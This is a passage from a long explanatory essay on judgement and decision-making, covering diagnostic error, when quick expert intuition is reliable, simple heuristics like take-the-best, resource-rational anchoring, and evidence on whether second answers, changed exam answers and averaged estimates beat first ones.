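Checklists and other structured assessments can catch things that doctors overlook. Etchells cites a study in which badly injured patients who had already had two full examinations were given a third, which found missed injuries in 9% of them. The study doesn't show whether the structure helped or whether any third look would have found as many. Etchells also cites a review of 109 studies on preventing diagnostic errors, most of which were too small or too weak to support general recommendations.

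Newman-Toker recommends a diagnostic time-out, in which doctors pause before acting and ask why the illness couldn't be something else, and also suggests writing a percentage beside every diagnosis. Both ideas apply to the case of the man with the brain tumour. With a percentage, for example, "vasculitis, 70%" is harder to mistake for a settled diagnosis than "vasculitis". But Newman-Toker gives no trial results for either idea.

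A simpler change would be to record only symptoms and signs in the triage note, not a diagnosis, as Ly and colleagues suggest. Doctors would lose some useful information whenever the nurse's guess was good. In the heart failure study they would have lost little, because they could still find the diagnosis in the patient's history.

### Missed diagnoses and extra tests

Newman-Toker cites an estimate that misdiagnosis causes serious, preventable harm to at least 150,000 Americans a year. In the Swiss hospitals, reviewers judged that errors had harmed 43 of the 52 patients, 5 of them severely. But considering more diagnoses usually leads to more tests, which can also harm patients. Scans expose patients to radiation, the dyes used in some scans can damage the kidneys, and a false alarm can lead to something as risky as a brain biopsy.

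In the heart failure study, when the nurse mentioned heart failure, doctors tested 4.6 fewer patients in every hundred and found 0.15 fewer embolisms at the visit. If the missing tests explain the missing diagnoses, testing about 31 more patients would have found one more embolism that day (the uncertainty in the 0.15 gives a range of about 20 to 58). When the nurse didn't mention heart failure, doctors tested 58 patients for each embolism they found. By this rough comparison, the skipped tests would have found embolisms at least as often as the tests doctors normally ordered.

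Testing everyone would be much less productive. Doctors didn't test about 85,000 of the unlabelled patients, and at most 850 of these were later found to have embolisms, so finding each one would have taken at least about 100 extra tests. Suppose a scan detects 90% of embolisms and gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without one. Among 1,000 of the untested patients, 10 of them with embolisms, it would find 9 embolisms and give about 50 false alarms. Some of the patients with false alarms would receive blood thinners they didn't need.

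If finding an embolism at the visit is worth 70 tests, doctors should test labelled patients as often as the others, but should not test everyone. The right number of tests depends on how much harm delayed diagnosis causes, which Ly and colleagues could not determine.

The man with the brain tumour had both too much testing and too little. Newman-Toker thinks his first scan was probably unnecessary, because he needed a better one whatever it showed. His second biopsy came only after later scans had shown months of growth. An earlier diagnosis might not have saved him, since more than 95% of patients with glioblastoma die within three years even with the best treatment. But it would have spared him months of toxic drugs for a disease he didn't have, and he might have chosen to spend more of that time with his family.

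## When a rapid answer is a sound rule

Doctors can test too much as well as too little, and people can also think too long. Those who defend quick judgement usually make one of three claims:

- A fast answer can be as accurate as a slow one, or more so.
- A fast answer can be worth more than a slower, more accurate one, because waiting has a cost.
- People can tell when to trust their own fast answers.

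Whether a rapid answer is correct, whether it is sensible to act on, and whether the person's confidence in it is reliable are separate questions. A driver who mistakes a shadow on the road for an obstacle is still right to brake. A chess master's instant move may be excellent, even though the master would have felt just as sure of a bad one.

### Where quick judgements are accurate

The psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts whose quick judgements worked, while Daniel Kahneman mostly studied quick judgements that failed. They set out to compare their views, expecting to disagree, but agreed on most points. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) explains when an expert's intuition deserves trust.

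In 1986, Klein and two colleagues studied how fire commanders choose a plan when they have no time to compare several. The researchers expected them to weigh up two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. If they couldn't fix the problem, they moved on to the next most plausible plan. Chess masters also tend to see the best moves at once. By one estimate, they can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

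Herbert Simon, one of the researchers behind that estimate, explained this kind of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. If Simon is right, quick judgements become skilled only under two conditions:

- **A regular environment.** There must be cues that are reliably related to what happens next, even if nobody can put them into words.
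- **Practice with feedback.** The person must have had enough practice to learn the cues, and must have found out quickly and clearly when they were wrong.

Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns seem to meet both conditions. They could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first couldn't explain how. When researchers asked them about particular babies, they described a range of signs. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

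A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but their choices reliably improve their chances, so they can learn which choices are good.

Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible. They point out that the 20th century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody can know how.

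Tetlock's result could mean that the events are unpredictable, or that experts get too little feedback to learn any regularities there are. Someone who makes a ten-year forecast waits ten years to see whether it was right and gets few attempts in a lifetime. Either way, a political expert's quick sense of what a country will be like in ten years deserves little trust.

Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century doctor often correctly predicted which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

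The evidence of skill is stronger for chess players than for fire commanders. Chess players have ratings based on wins and losses, whereas researchers usually identify expert commanders by asking their colleagues. Colleagues can probably tell a good commander from a poor one, but their opinions don't show how often the good one is right or whether a slower method would do better.

Experts may also be skilled at only part of their job. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and a financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Larrick and Feiler report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been wide agreement since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under certain conditions.

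### Why confidence is a poor guide

A guess and a skilled judgement can both come to mind immediately and feel right, so a person can't tell from the feeling which one they have. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence depends largely on how well a person's information fits together, which can have little to do with the quality of that information. For example, a reader can feel sure of a story because three newspapers reported it, even though all three took it from one agency.

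As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had come to know each candidate and could predict how well the man would perform. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in the next one. He later called this confidence the illusion of validity.

People can accept a wrong answer even when it is easy to check. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at leading American universities got this problem wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

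Success is not reliable evidence of good instincts if it could easily be luck. If 1,000 investors each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 of them will beat it five years running. They will have impressive records and will think they have good reason to trust their instincts.

People in some jobs, such as weather forecasting and engineering, seem to know their limits and often refuse to judge matters outside their field. Kahneman and Klein think clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes help to explain this. But this also means that confidence is least informative in work that gives people little feedback, where they most need a guide. It is better to ask how regular the environment is and how the person making the judgement could have learned its patterns.

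### Take-the-best

A formula can often use cues that are too weak for people to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared formulas with human judges, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the judges in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage of consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days.

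A heuristic is a simple rule for making a judgement while ignoring part of the available information. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball by watching it and running so that the angle of their gaze stays constant, without considering its speed, its spin or the wind.

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with 1980s data on homelessness in American cities. In the table, 1 marks a value that tends to go with more homelessness.

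| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Has rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Homeless people per million** | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

The cues are listed in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right, counting only pairs in which the two cities differ on that cue. Among these four cities, four pairs differ on rent control, and the cue points to the right city in three of them, so its validity is 0.75. In the full set of 50 cities, its validity is 0.90.

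Someone who has heard of both cities then follows three steps. (If they have heard of only one, and better-known cities tend to score higher, they choose that one.)

1. Look at the most valid cue.
2. If only one city has a 1, stop. Otherwise go on to the next cue, and guess if there are none left.
3. Choose the city with the 1.

Rent control doesn't distinguish Chicago from New Orleans because neither city has it. The next cue is vacant homes, where Chicago has a 1 and New Orleans a 0, so the answer is Chicago, which is right. For New York and Chicago, rent control alone gives the answer New York, which is wrong. Across all six pairs, take-the-best gets five right and needs two cues on average. Tallying, which means counting each city's 1s, gives the same six answers but uses every cue each time.

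In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with tallying and multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each cue the weight that best fits the known cases and then adds up the weighted cues. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, rainfall, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases in a data set and tested it on the other half.

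Regression fitted the known cases best, but on new cases take-the-best was the most accurate on average, and tallying also predicted better than regression. Take-the-best needed only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall asking experienced decision theorists to guess the result. The theorists consistently expected take-the-best to be 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than regression, and none thought it would perform best.

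### How ignoring information can help

A method that learns from past cases can make two kinds of error. Bias, in the statistical sense, is how far its predictions are from the truth on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. For a prediction of a quantity, the two combine as follows:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

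Noise is the part of prediction error that no method could remove. A simple rule usually has more bias, because it leaves out things that matter. But it has less variance, because it has less room to overfit, which means fitting accidents of the sample as if they were real patterns.

Suppose an estate agent wants to predict house prices. One formula uses ten features of each house and has no bias, but after learning from 25 sales, its predictions typically vary by $10,000 from sample to sample. Another uses only floor area. It has a typical bias of $6,000 however many sales it learns from, and after 25 sales its predictions vary by $5,000. Four times as many sales would cut each formula's variance to about a quarter.

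| | Bias² | Variance | Total, without noise |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ten features, 25 sales | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Floor area only, 25 sales | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Ten features, 100 sales | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Floor area only, 100 sales | 36 | 6 | 42 |

The simple formula is better with 25 sales and worse with 100. The smallest data set in the contest had 11 cases, so each method had five or six to learn from.

Take-the-best benefits from simplicity even in how it orders its cues. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a test on the populations of 83 German cities, with nine cues. A computer tried every possible order and picked the one that worked best for half of the cities. On the other half, this order was less accurate than a simple ranking of the cues by validity.

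These results are compatible with Good's theorem, under which free evidence can't make a choice worse on average, because the theorem assumes that people use the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. Ordinary regression doesn't, because it treats the weights that best fit the sample as if they were the true ones. Two Bayesian methods were slightly more accurate than take-the-best on the same 20 data sets. The better of them took days of computing time and was ahead by at most about three percentage points. Extra information is therefore useful to someone who can handle it properly, but a person with few past cases and no computer may do better without it.

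Critics reply that regression was a weak comparison. The psychologist Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against neural networks and other learning methods on the city population problem, and it did well, but not noticeably better than the other methods. Statisticians can also reduce variance without discarding any cues, by moving all the weights partway towards zero.

Chater and colleagues also argue that the usual norms of reasoning are still needed to explain why a simple rule succeeds. Gigerenzer and colleagues supply part of that explanation. If the cues deserve weights such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, each cue outweighs all the later ones combined, so the first cue on which the options differ decides the answer, and no other set of weights can do better. The weights followed this pattern in 4 of the 20 data sets. When many cues have similar value, several together should be able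 to outweigh the best one, so a method that adds them up has the advantage.

Take-the-best also needs more information than it appears to, because someone has to learn the order of the cues first. For the homelessness data, a computer worked out the order from all 300 pairs of 25 cities. But the order may not need to be very good. A version that takes the cues in random order was not far behind tallying and regression on new cases.

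People can learn when take-the-best works if they get feedback. In an experiment by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto, participants acted as bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best was right about 90% of the time for one group, while a method that added up all the cues was right about 90% of the time for the other. With feedback, the first group's choices came to match take-the-best more often, and the second group's came to match it less often.

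### Stopping early to save time

A fast answer can be the best choice even when it is less accurate. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argues that this may explain anchoring. In the model, a person starts from the anchor and considers a small random change. They adopt the new figure if it seems more plausible, and sometimes even if it seems slightly less plausible. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects the estimate. But each step takes the same time, and early steps improve the estimate more than later ones, so it can be rational to stop while the estimate is still biased toward the anchor.

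Suppose an anchor is 100 units away from the estimate a person would reach with unlimited thought, and each step of adjustment removes 20% of the remaining gap. If effort is measured in the same units as error, a step is worth taking as long as it removes more error than the effort it takes.

| Step | Removes | Leaves a gap of |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | 20.0 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 32.8 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 26.2 |
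| 11 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| 12 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

If each step away from the anchor adds 2 to a person's total loss, they should take 11 steps and leave an error of 8.6. If each step adds 8, they should take 5 and leave an error of 32.8. Their total loss is then 72.8 (40 for the steps and 32.8 for the error), compared with 96.6 if they had taken 11 steps. On this account, a person who uses their time well will still give estimates that lean towards the anchor, and will lean further when time is more valuable.

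The argument has a gap because Lieder's calculation leaves out the option of correcting a predictable bias. Someone who learns that they usually adjust only two-thirds of the way from the anchor to the correct answer could make each adjustment 50% larger, which takes almost no time. This would also increase their random errors by about half, so it wouldn't always improve their estimates.

It also takes the anchor as given. Lieder defends this by treating the anchor as a hint, but that defense doesn't apply when the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune or a slot machine.

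Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2017), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people adjust less when they are penalised for taking longer. Participants predicted when a commuter's bus would leave, after seeing the timetable, the time he reached the stop and ten previous departures. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points a second, in some they lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in others both penalties or neither applied.

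In the first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, participants chose their own starting point. In the second, with 43, they first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far their answers moved from the estimated starting point towards the actual departure time.

| | Errors free | Errors costly |
|--|--|--|
| *Own starting point* | | |
| Time free | 43.6% | 57.8% |
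| Time costly | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| *Given starting point* | | |
| Time free | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Time costly | 24.5% | 32.0% |

Charging for time cut the average adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0% in the first experiment and from 37.2% to 28.2% in the second. Charging for errors increased the average adjustment in both experiments.

These percentages exaggerate the bias. The researchers drew each departure time at random from a range of likely ones, so nobody could have predicted it exactly. Even the best possible forecaster would have guessed too late for the shortest delays and too early for the longest, because good forecasts vary less than the events they predict. The differences between the rounds still suggest that people give up accuracy to save time. Röseler and colleagues object that the task is so unlike the usual anchoring experiments that it is hard to say whether the effect is anchoring.

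Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure in their own studies, which is a problem for Lieder's account because it predicts more anchoring when people have less time. These studies set deadlines instead of charging for time and didn't reward accuracy, so participants might have planned only a few steps and finished them before the deadline. But with the classic questions, people who had no deadline took longer and were just as anchored. If both groups had finished adjusting by the deadline, a shortage of time doesn't explain why the group without a deadline stopped adjusting when it did.

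The metastudy's finding on cognitive load fits Lieder's account, but its finding on payment seems not to. Lieder explains similar results by arguing that when someone knows almost nothing about the quantity, extra steps achieve little, so payment shouldn't help much. The model shows that leaning towards an anchor can be the best use of limited time, but it is much less clear that this is why people do it.

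### Judging the inquiry as well as the answer

Lieder judges how a person reached an estimate as well as whether it fits what they know. In *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad defends this approach for inquiry in general. He replies to three other philosophers in Syndicate's online discussion of the book, which opens with *Symposium Introduction*.

Thorstad starts from the fact that people have little time, imperfect memories and limited powers of reasoning. Judging them only by whether their beliefs fit together and match the evidence ignores what they would need to form such beliefs. He holds that people should conduct whatever inquiry would do the most good, given their evidence. Knowledge and accuracy count as goods, but so does everything else they could do with the time. To be rational, they must also respond correctly to the reasons for choosing that inquiry.

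Two engineers might stop at the same anchored estimate of the load on a shelf. One is putting up a shelf for paperbacks and has other work to do, so stopping is right. The other is designing a warehouse, where an error could do more harm, and is wrong to stop just because he can't be bothered to go on, even though his estimate is equally good.

Thorstad thinks an estimate can be unjustified even when it was sensible to stop there, because beliefs still have to fit the evidence. Detective Tupper formed a belief without taking one of his facts into account. If he had an emergency to deal with, he might have been right to stop thinking, but his belief would still have been unjustified. Herbert Simon, as Thorstad reads him, held instead that a belief is rational if a rational process produced it, which would make Tupper's belief rational as well as his decision to stop.

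Alexandra Peláez objects that inquiry has standards of its own. People who investigate a conspiracy theory may be wasting their time, but they can still do it well or badly, depending on whether they use reliable sources and weigh the evidence on the other side. Thorstad can accept this, because whether someone inquires well is a separate question from whether they ought to be inquiring, just as skill at picking locks doesn't give a burglar a reason to pick one.

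Z Quanbeck's objection is more damaging to the defence of anchoring. Thorstad counts an inquiry as rational only if it is the best thing the person could be doing, and hardly anyone meets that standard. A person who reads celebrity gossip, for example, could almost always spend the time on something more valuable. So even if anchoring gives fairly accurate answers for little effort, that doesn't show that the person was rational by Thorstad's standard. Quanbeck suggests using several standards, so that an inquiry can be a good way to get at the truth without being the best use of the person's time.

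Thorstad replies that any theory that requires the best option is hard to live up to, and that people can often find a good option even if they miss the best one. Adding separate standards might also demand more of people. The philosopher Derek Parfit read philosophy while brushing his teeth, and a standard that covers only knowledge might require everyone to do the same. But Quanbeck seems right on the narrower point that Lieder's calculation shows how long to spend on a question once someone has decided to answer it, and can't show that the question was worth asking.

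Jeremy Shipley accepts most of Thorstad's view but asks how much evidence is enough for belief. He suggests that only evidence can support a belief, but that practical needs help determine how much is enough. Thorstad considers this compatible with the book and takes no side. If Shipley is right, the warehouse designer needs more evidence than the reader with the paperbacks, both to stop inquiring and to believe the answer.

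### A test for trusting a first answer

Confidence is a poor guide to when to go with a first answer, so a person can ask four questions instead.

1. **Is the environment regular?** If similar cases often turn out differently, thinking longer about this one is unlikely to help much. It is better to start from how such cases usually turn out, or to use a simple formula based on past ones.
2. **Has the person had prompt, clear feedback on this task?** Feedback on a related task isn't enough. Without it, their first answer is a guess, however experienced they are.
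3. **What would a mistake cost, and how far would more thought reduce the chance of one?**
4. **What would the delay cost?**

The first two questions concern accuracy. The last two combine into a rough rule that further thought is worthwhile if the fall in the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the harm the mistake would do, is greater than the harm from the delay. The sequential test gives an exact version of this rule for repeated signals.

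Suppose a fire commander's first plan has a 10% chance of failing, studying the plan for five minutes would reduce this to 6%, and a failure would do $500,000 of extra damage. Studying the plan is worth 4% of $500,000, or $20,000. If the fire does $50,000 of damage in those five minutes, the commander should act at once. An architect choosing sprinklers for the same building, with the same chances and possible damage, should take the five minutes because the delay does no damage.

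| Case | Regular? | Feedback? | Cost of a mistake | Cost of delay | What to do |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Commander at an ordinary house fire | Yes | Yes | High | High | Use the first plan that seems to work |
| Chess master with a minute left | Yes | Yes | Low | High | Play the first good move |
| Chess master with an hour left | Yes | Yes | Low | Low | Check the first move before playing it |
| Loan officer with a new applicant | Weakly | Slow | Moderate | Low | Use a formula based on past loans |
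| Expert on a country's politics in ten years | Hardly | Years late | Varies | Low | Give a wide range of outcomes |
| Commander at a skyscraper with damaged fireproofing | Partly | No | High | High | Act, but keep the plan easy to reverse |

The skyscraper is the hardest case because the commander has to decide quickly without the experience that makes quick decisions reliable. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. A commander who notices this can still send crews in at once, but keep them close to an exit and watch for signs that the building isn't behaving like familiar ones.

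## Whether second answers are better than first ones

Even with time to spare, checking a first answer is worthwhile only if the second answer tends to be better when the two differ. Researchers have tested this by recording a first and a later answer from the same person.

### Fast and slow answers to the same problem

Shane Frederick, who included the bat-and-ball problem in a 2005 test, reported that people who solve it often think of the wrong answer, 10 cents, first. An influential theory of reasoning treats this as typical. It holds that a tempting wrong answer comes to mind at once, and that people who end up right have corrected it by thinking. Experiments in which right answers took longer than wrong ones fit the theory, but someone who works slowly towards the right answer may never have considered the wrong one.

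The two-response method is a more direct test of the theory. People answer a problem before they have had time to think, and then answer it again. Bago and De Neys (2017) used this method in *Fast logic* with 419 people and two kinds of problem. In one kind, participants learn that a study included 995 accountants and 5 clowns and that one member, "Person L", is funny. Person L is still more likely to be an accountant. In the other kind, participants judge whether a conclusion follows logically, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." Here the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the first two statements.

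In the strictest version, participants first memorise a pattern of four dots in a grid, which leaves them little capacity for deliberate reasoning. They then read the problem line by line and have three seconds to answer once the last line appears. Another group had needed nearly that long just to read the line and click. After rating their confidence, participants see the problem again and take as long as they like. (In this version they still had to remember the dots during the second answer. Other versions used only the deadline, only the dots for the first answer, or neither.)

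These are the average results for problems with a tempting wrong answer:

| First answer, then final answer | Clowns and accountants | Logic |
|--|--|--|
| Right, right | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong, right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, wrong | 3% | 4% |
| Wrong, wrong | 57% | 48% |

Of the final answers that were right, 75% in the first kind of problem and 88% in the second had been right from the start. The deadline and the dots didn't make right first answers less common, so participants probably weren't using slow reasoning to reach them. Answering a second time raised accuracy only from 33% to 40% in the first kind of problem and from 46% to 48% in the second.

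Some of the right first answers must have been lucky guesses, since every problem had only two options. To estimate how many, we can use Bago and De Neys's easier versions, in which the tempting answer was right. People's first answers were wrong on 8% of the easier clown problems and 23% of the easier logic problems. A guess between two options is as likely to be right as wrong, so even if all those errors were guesses, only about another 8% of the clown answers and 23% of the logic answers were right by luck. If people guessed no more often on the hard problems, at most about a quarter of the right first answers about clowns were lucky guesses, but perhaps half of those about logic were.

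*Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes the same pattern in other research that asked people to rethink a quick answer. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* reviews criticisms of the idea that people have logical intuitions. Some critics attribute the supporting results to the wording or format of the problems, and others think people who answer wrongly may have misunderstood the question. The clown problem does have an easy shortcut, since picking the larger group gives the right answer.

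The participants also had little reason to think hard the second time, because they earned at most 50 cents for the whole experiment. The results show that people who solve such problems often see the answer quickly, but not how much trying hard would help the rest.

### First leanings in job choices

People stay with their first leaning in larger decisions too, and more often than they expect. In the study that Yudkowsky cited, Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average, the colleagues put the chance of taking the offer they favoured at 66%, but 23 of the 24 took it.

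Luck is an unlikely explanation. If each person had a 66% chance of following their first leaning, the chance of so few departing from it would be only about 1 in 1,600. But the sample is too small to show how often people switch in general, since the true rate could plausibly be anything up to about 21%.

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, explains such underconfidence by distinguishing the strength of evidence from its weight. When two offers are similar, the preference for one of them feels slight. But people know their own tastes well, so even a slight preference is a good guide to what they will do. In a related experiment, people played a series of games in which they could cooperate with a partner or betray them. They were slightly underconfident about their own choices and clearly overconfident about those of a partner they had met only briefly.

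People can also be overconfident about themselves. In a 1990 study by Robert Vallone and colleagues, people predicted various actions of their own and were right about 70% of the time. When they were at least 90% sure, they were wrong about a quarter of the time.

A person may stick with a first leaning because it was right or because it affected how they thought afterwards. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak asked people how much they valued various features of two job offers before, during and after choosing between them. As people decided, they placed more value on the features of the offer they would eventually choose and less on those of the other offer. So someone who compares the offers again near the end will find the favourite more attractive partly because it is already the favourite.

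People don't seem to notice these shifts in their preferences. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two studies, each lasting a year, of graduating students looking for work. The students thought their preferences had been more consistent than they were. A final choice that matches the first leaning is therefore weak evidence that the leaning was right. Job seekers could get a more independent second opinion by writing down how much salary, location and hours matter to them before any offers arrive.

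### Changed exam answers

In an exam, it is easier to tell whether a change of mind was an improvement. Most students believe they should stick with their first answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) examined the answers that students had changed. About half of the changes went from wrong to right, a quarter from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. With one mark per question, each change therefore gained about a quarter of a mark on average.

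None of 33 earlier studies found that people did worse by changing their answers, according to an article from NYU Stern, a business school. The evidence covers seven decades and includes timed and untimed tests, on paper and on computers.

Kruger and his colleagues argue that students distrust changing their answers because of regret. A student who changes a right answer to a wrong one thinks "if only I had left it alone", and feels more regret than a student who considered the right answer but kept a wrong one, though both lose the same number of marks. Harmful changes are therefore easier to remember, so students who look back on their exams seem to find good evidence for trusting their first instinct.

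### Why people shouldn't change answers at random

These results don't mean that students would gain by changing more answers, because students change the answers they doubt and leave the ones they are sure of. Suppose a student has 75 right answers out of 100, with four options per question. If the student changes four doubtful answers with the usual results, two become right, one becomes wrong and one stays wrong, for a gain of one mark. Changing four answers at random would lose nearly three marks on average, because about three of them would have been right and the fourth would have only a one in three chance of becoming right.

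Bago and De Neys's data show how well people choose which answers to change. Because each question had only two options, every change either corrected a mistake or created one. If people had chosen at random which answers to change, the share of changes that were corrections would have matched the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Problems | First answers that were wrong | Changes that were corrections |
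|--|--|--|
| Clowns and accountants, easier | 8% | 70% |
| Logic, easier | 23% | 53% |
| Clowns and accountants, hard | 67% | 76% |
| Logic, hard | 54% | 63% |

On the easier problems, people were much better than chance at finding their mistakes. On the hard ones they were only slightly better than chance, and the changes helped mainly because so many first answers were wrong. Bago and De Neys also found that people's initial confidence was lower for the answers they later changed.

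The exam results also can't show whether students change too few answers, because that depends on the answers they thought about changing but kept. If superstition about first instincts held them back, changing those answers would often have gained marks. But if they had already switched whenever they found a better option, further changes would probably have lost marks. Some of the successful changes may also have corrected slips, such as ticking the wrong box, in which case they provide little evidence about the value of rethinking.

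A student who remembers a relevant fact or realizes they misread a word should change their answer, even if the first one felt right, but nervousness alone isn't a reason to change it.

### Averaging two estimates

People who make two numerical estimates can average them instead of choosing one. In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Half guessed again immediately, and the other half guessed again three weeks later. In both groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess. Mind Hacks' *Average guesses to hit the mark* (2008) quotes figures from *The Economist* that put the gain at 6.5% for immediate second guesses and 16% for those made after three weeks.

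Averaging helps when the two guesses are wrong in different ways. If they are equally accurate on the whole and r is the correlation between their errors, then

squared error of the average = squared error of one guess × (1 + r) / 2

Averaging two guesses halves the squared error if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but doesn't help if r is 1, because the second guess repeats the first mistake. If the 6.5% and 16% are reductions in squared error, they imply correlations of about 0.87 and 0.68. After three weeks, people have probably forgotten their first guess and some of the thoughts behind it, so they are less likely to repeat the same mistake.

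In 2014, Sara Steegen and colleagues published a preregistered replication. A teaching exercise from McGraw Hill quotes their conclusion that the average of two guesses is more accurate than either guess alone.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested a way to get a different second guess without waiting. They asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. About half then simply estimated again. The others had to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a new estimate on that basis.

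| First estimate averaged with | Average gain in accuracy | Pairs with the true date between them |
|--|--|--|
| A repeated estimate | 0.3 points | 7.9% |
| An estimate that assumed the first was wrong | 4.1 points | 13.6% |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1 points | 17.6% |

The last column helps explain the gains. If the truth is 100 and a person guesses 110 and then 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. If the second guess is 120 instead, the average is 115, which is worse than the first guess. After a first guess of 110, averaging helps if the second guess is between 70 and 110, so a second guess on the other side of the truth can be nearly three times as far off as the first and still help.

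Of the 50 students who assumed they were wrong, 36 benefited from averaging and 12 did worse. Only the better of their two estimates counted towards a prize, which also gave them a reason to be bold. Herzog and Hertwig gave the same incentive to another 50 people who simply estimated again, and these people still gained only 0.7 points.

In their critique, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, White and Antonakis question whether the instructions made so large a difference. One reason for caution is that Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median gain over the 40 questions. A student who repeated more than half of their estimates would have a median gain of zero, even if the other estimates improved a lot.

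Deciding whether the first guess was too high or too low can also backfire. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that asking people this question often made their second guess more extreme than their first. This helped when the true answer was extreme, but for most other questions it reduced, and sometimes removed, the benefit of averaging the two guesses. Thinking of reasons for a mistake may be safer than deciding at once whether the guess was too high or too low.

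Even under good conditions, averaging more guesses from one person reduces error only up to a limit. The squared error approaches r times that of a single guess, because the shared part of the error never cancels out. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* summarises research in which this limit was about half the error of the first guess. Adding a single guess from another person reduced the error by about as much, so asking a friend is usually better than guessing repeatedly. Longer waits between a person's guesses again led to larger gains.

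### Forecasters who revise often

In a forecast about the news, the second answer can draw on new evidence as well as more thought. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people in a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters gave probabilities for geopolitical events and could revise them until the question closed. The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

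2 × (1 − probability given to the right answer)²

Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, a first one and one revision, and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. Atanasov and colleagues divided forecasters by how often and how far they revised on one set of questions, then compared their scores on another set:

| Revisions | Brier score |
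|--|--|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |

People who follow Bayes' rule and make small revisions also tend to make frequent ones. A forecast that starts at 50% has an expected movement (the sum of its squared revisions) of 0.25, which is equal to one jump of 50 points or 25 revisions of 10 points each. In the tournament, though, the two habits were only weakly related, and they seem to be linked to accuracy in different ways.

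Forecasters who revised often were no more accurate at first than the others, but their last forecasts were much better. They also clicked on more news links. Frequent revision therefore probably helps, because it brings in new information and replaces outdated forecasts. But forecasters who often re-entered exactly the same probability were slightly less accurate than those who rarely did, so looking at a question again isn't enough by itself.

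Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. They scored higher than others on tests of reasoning but didn't follow more news.

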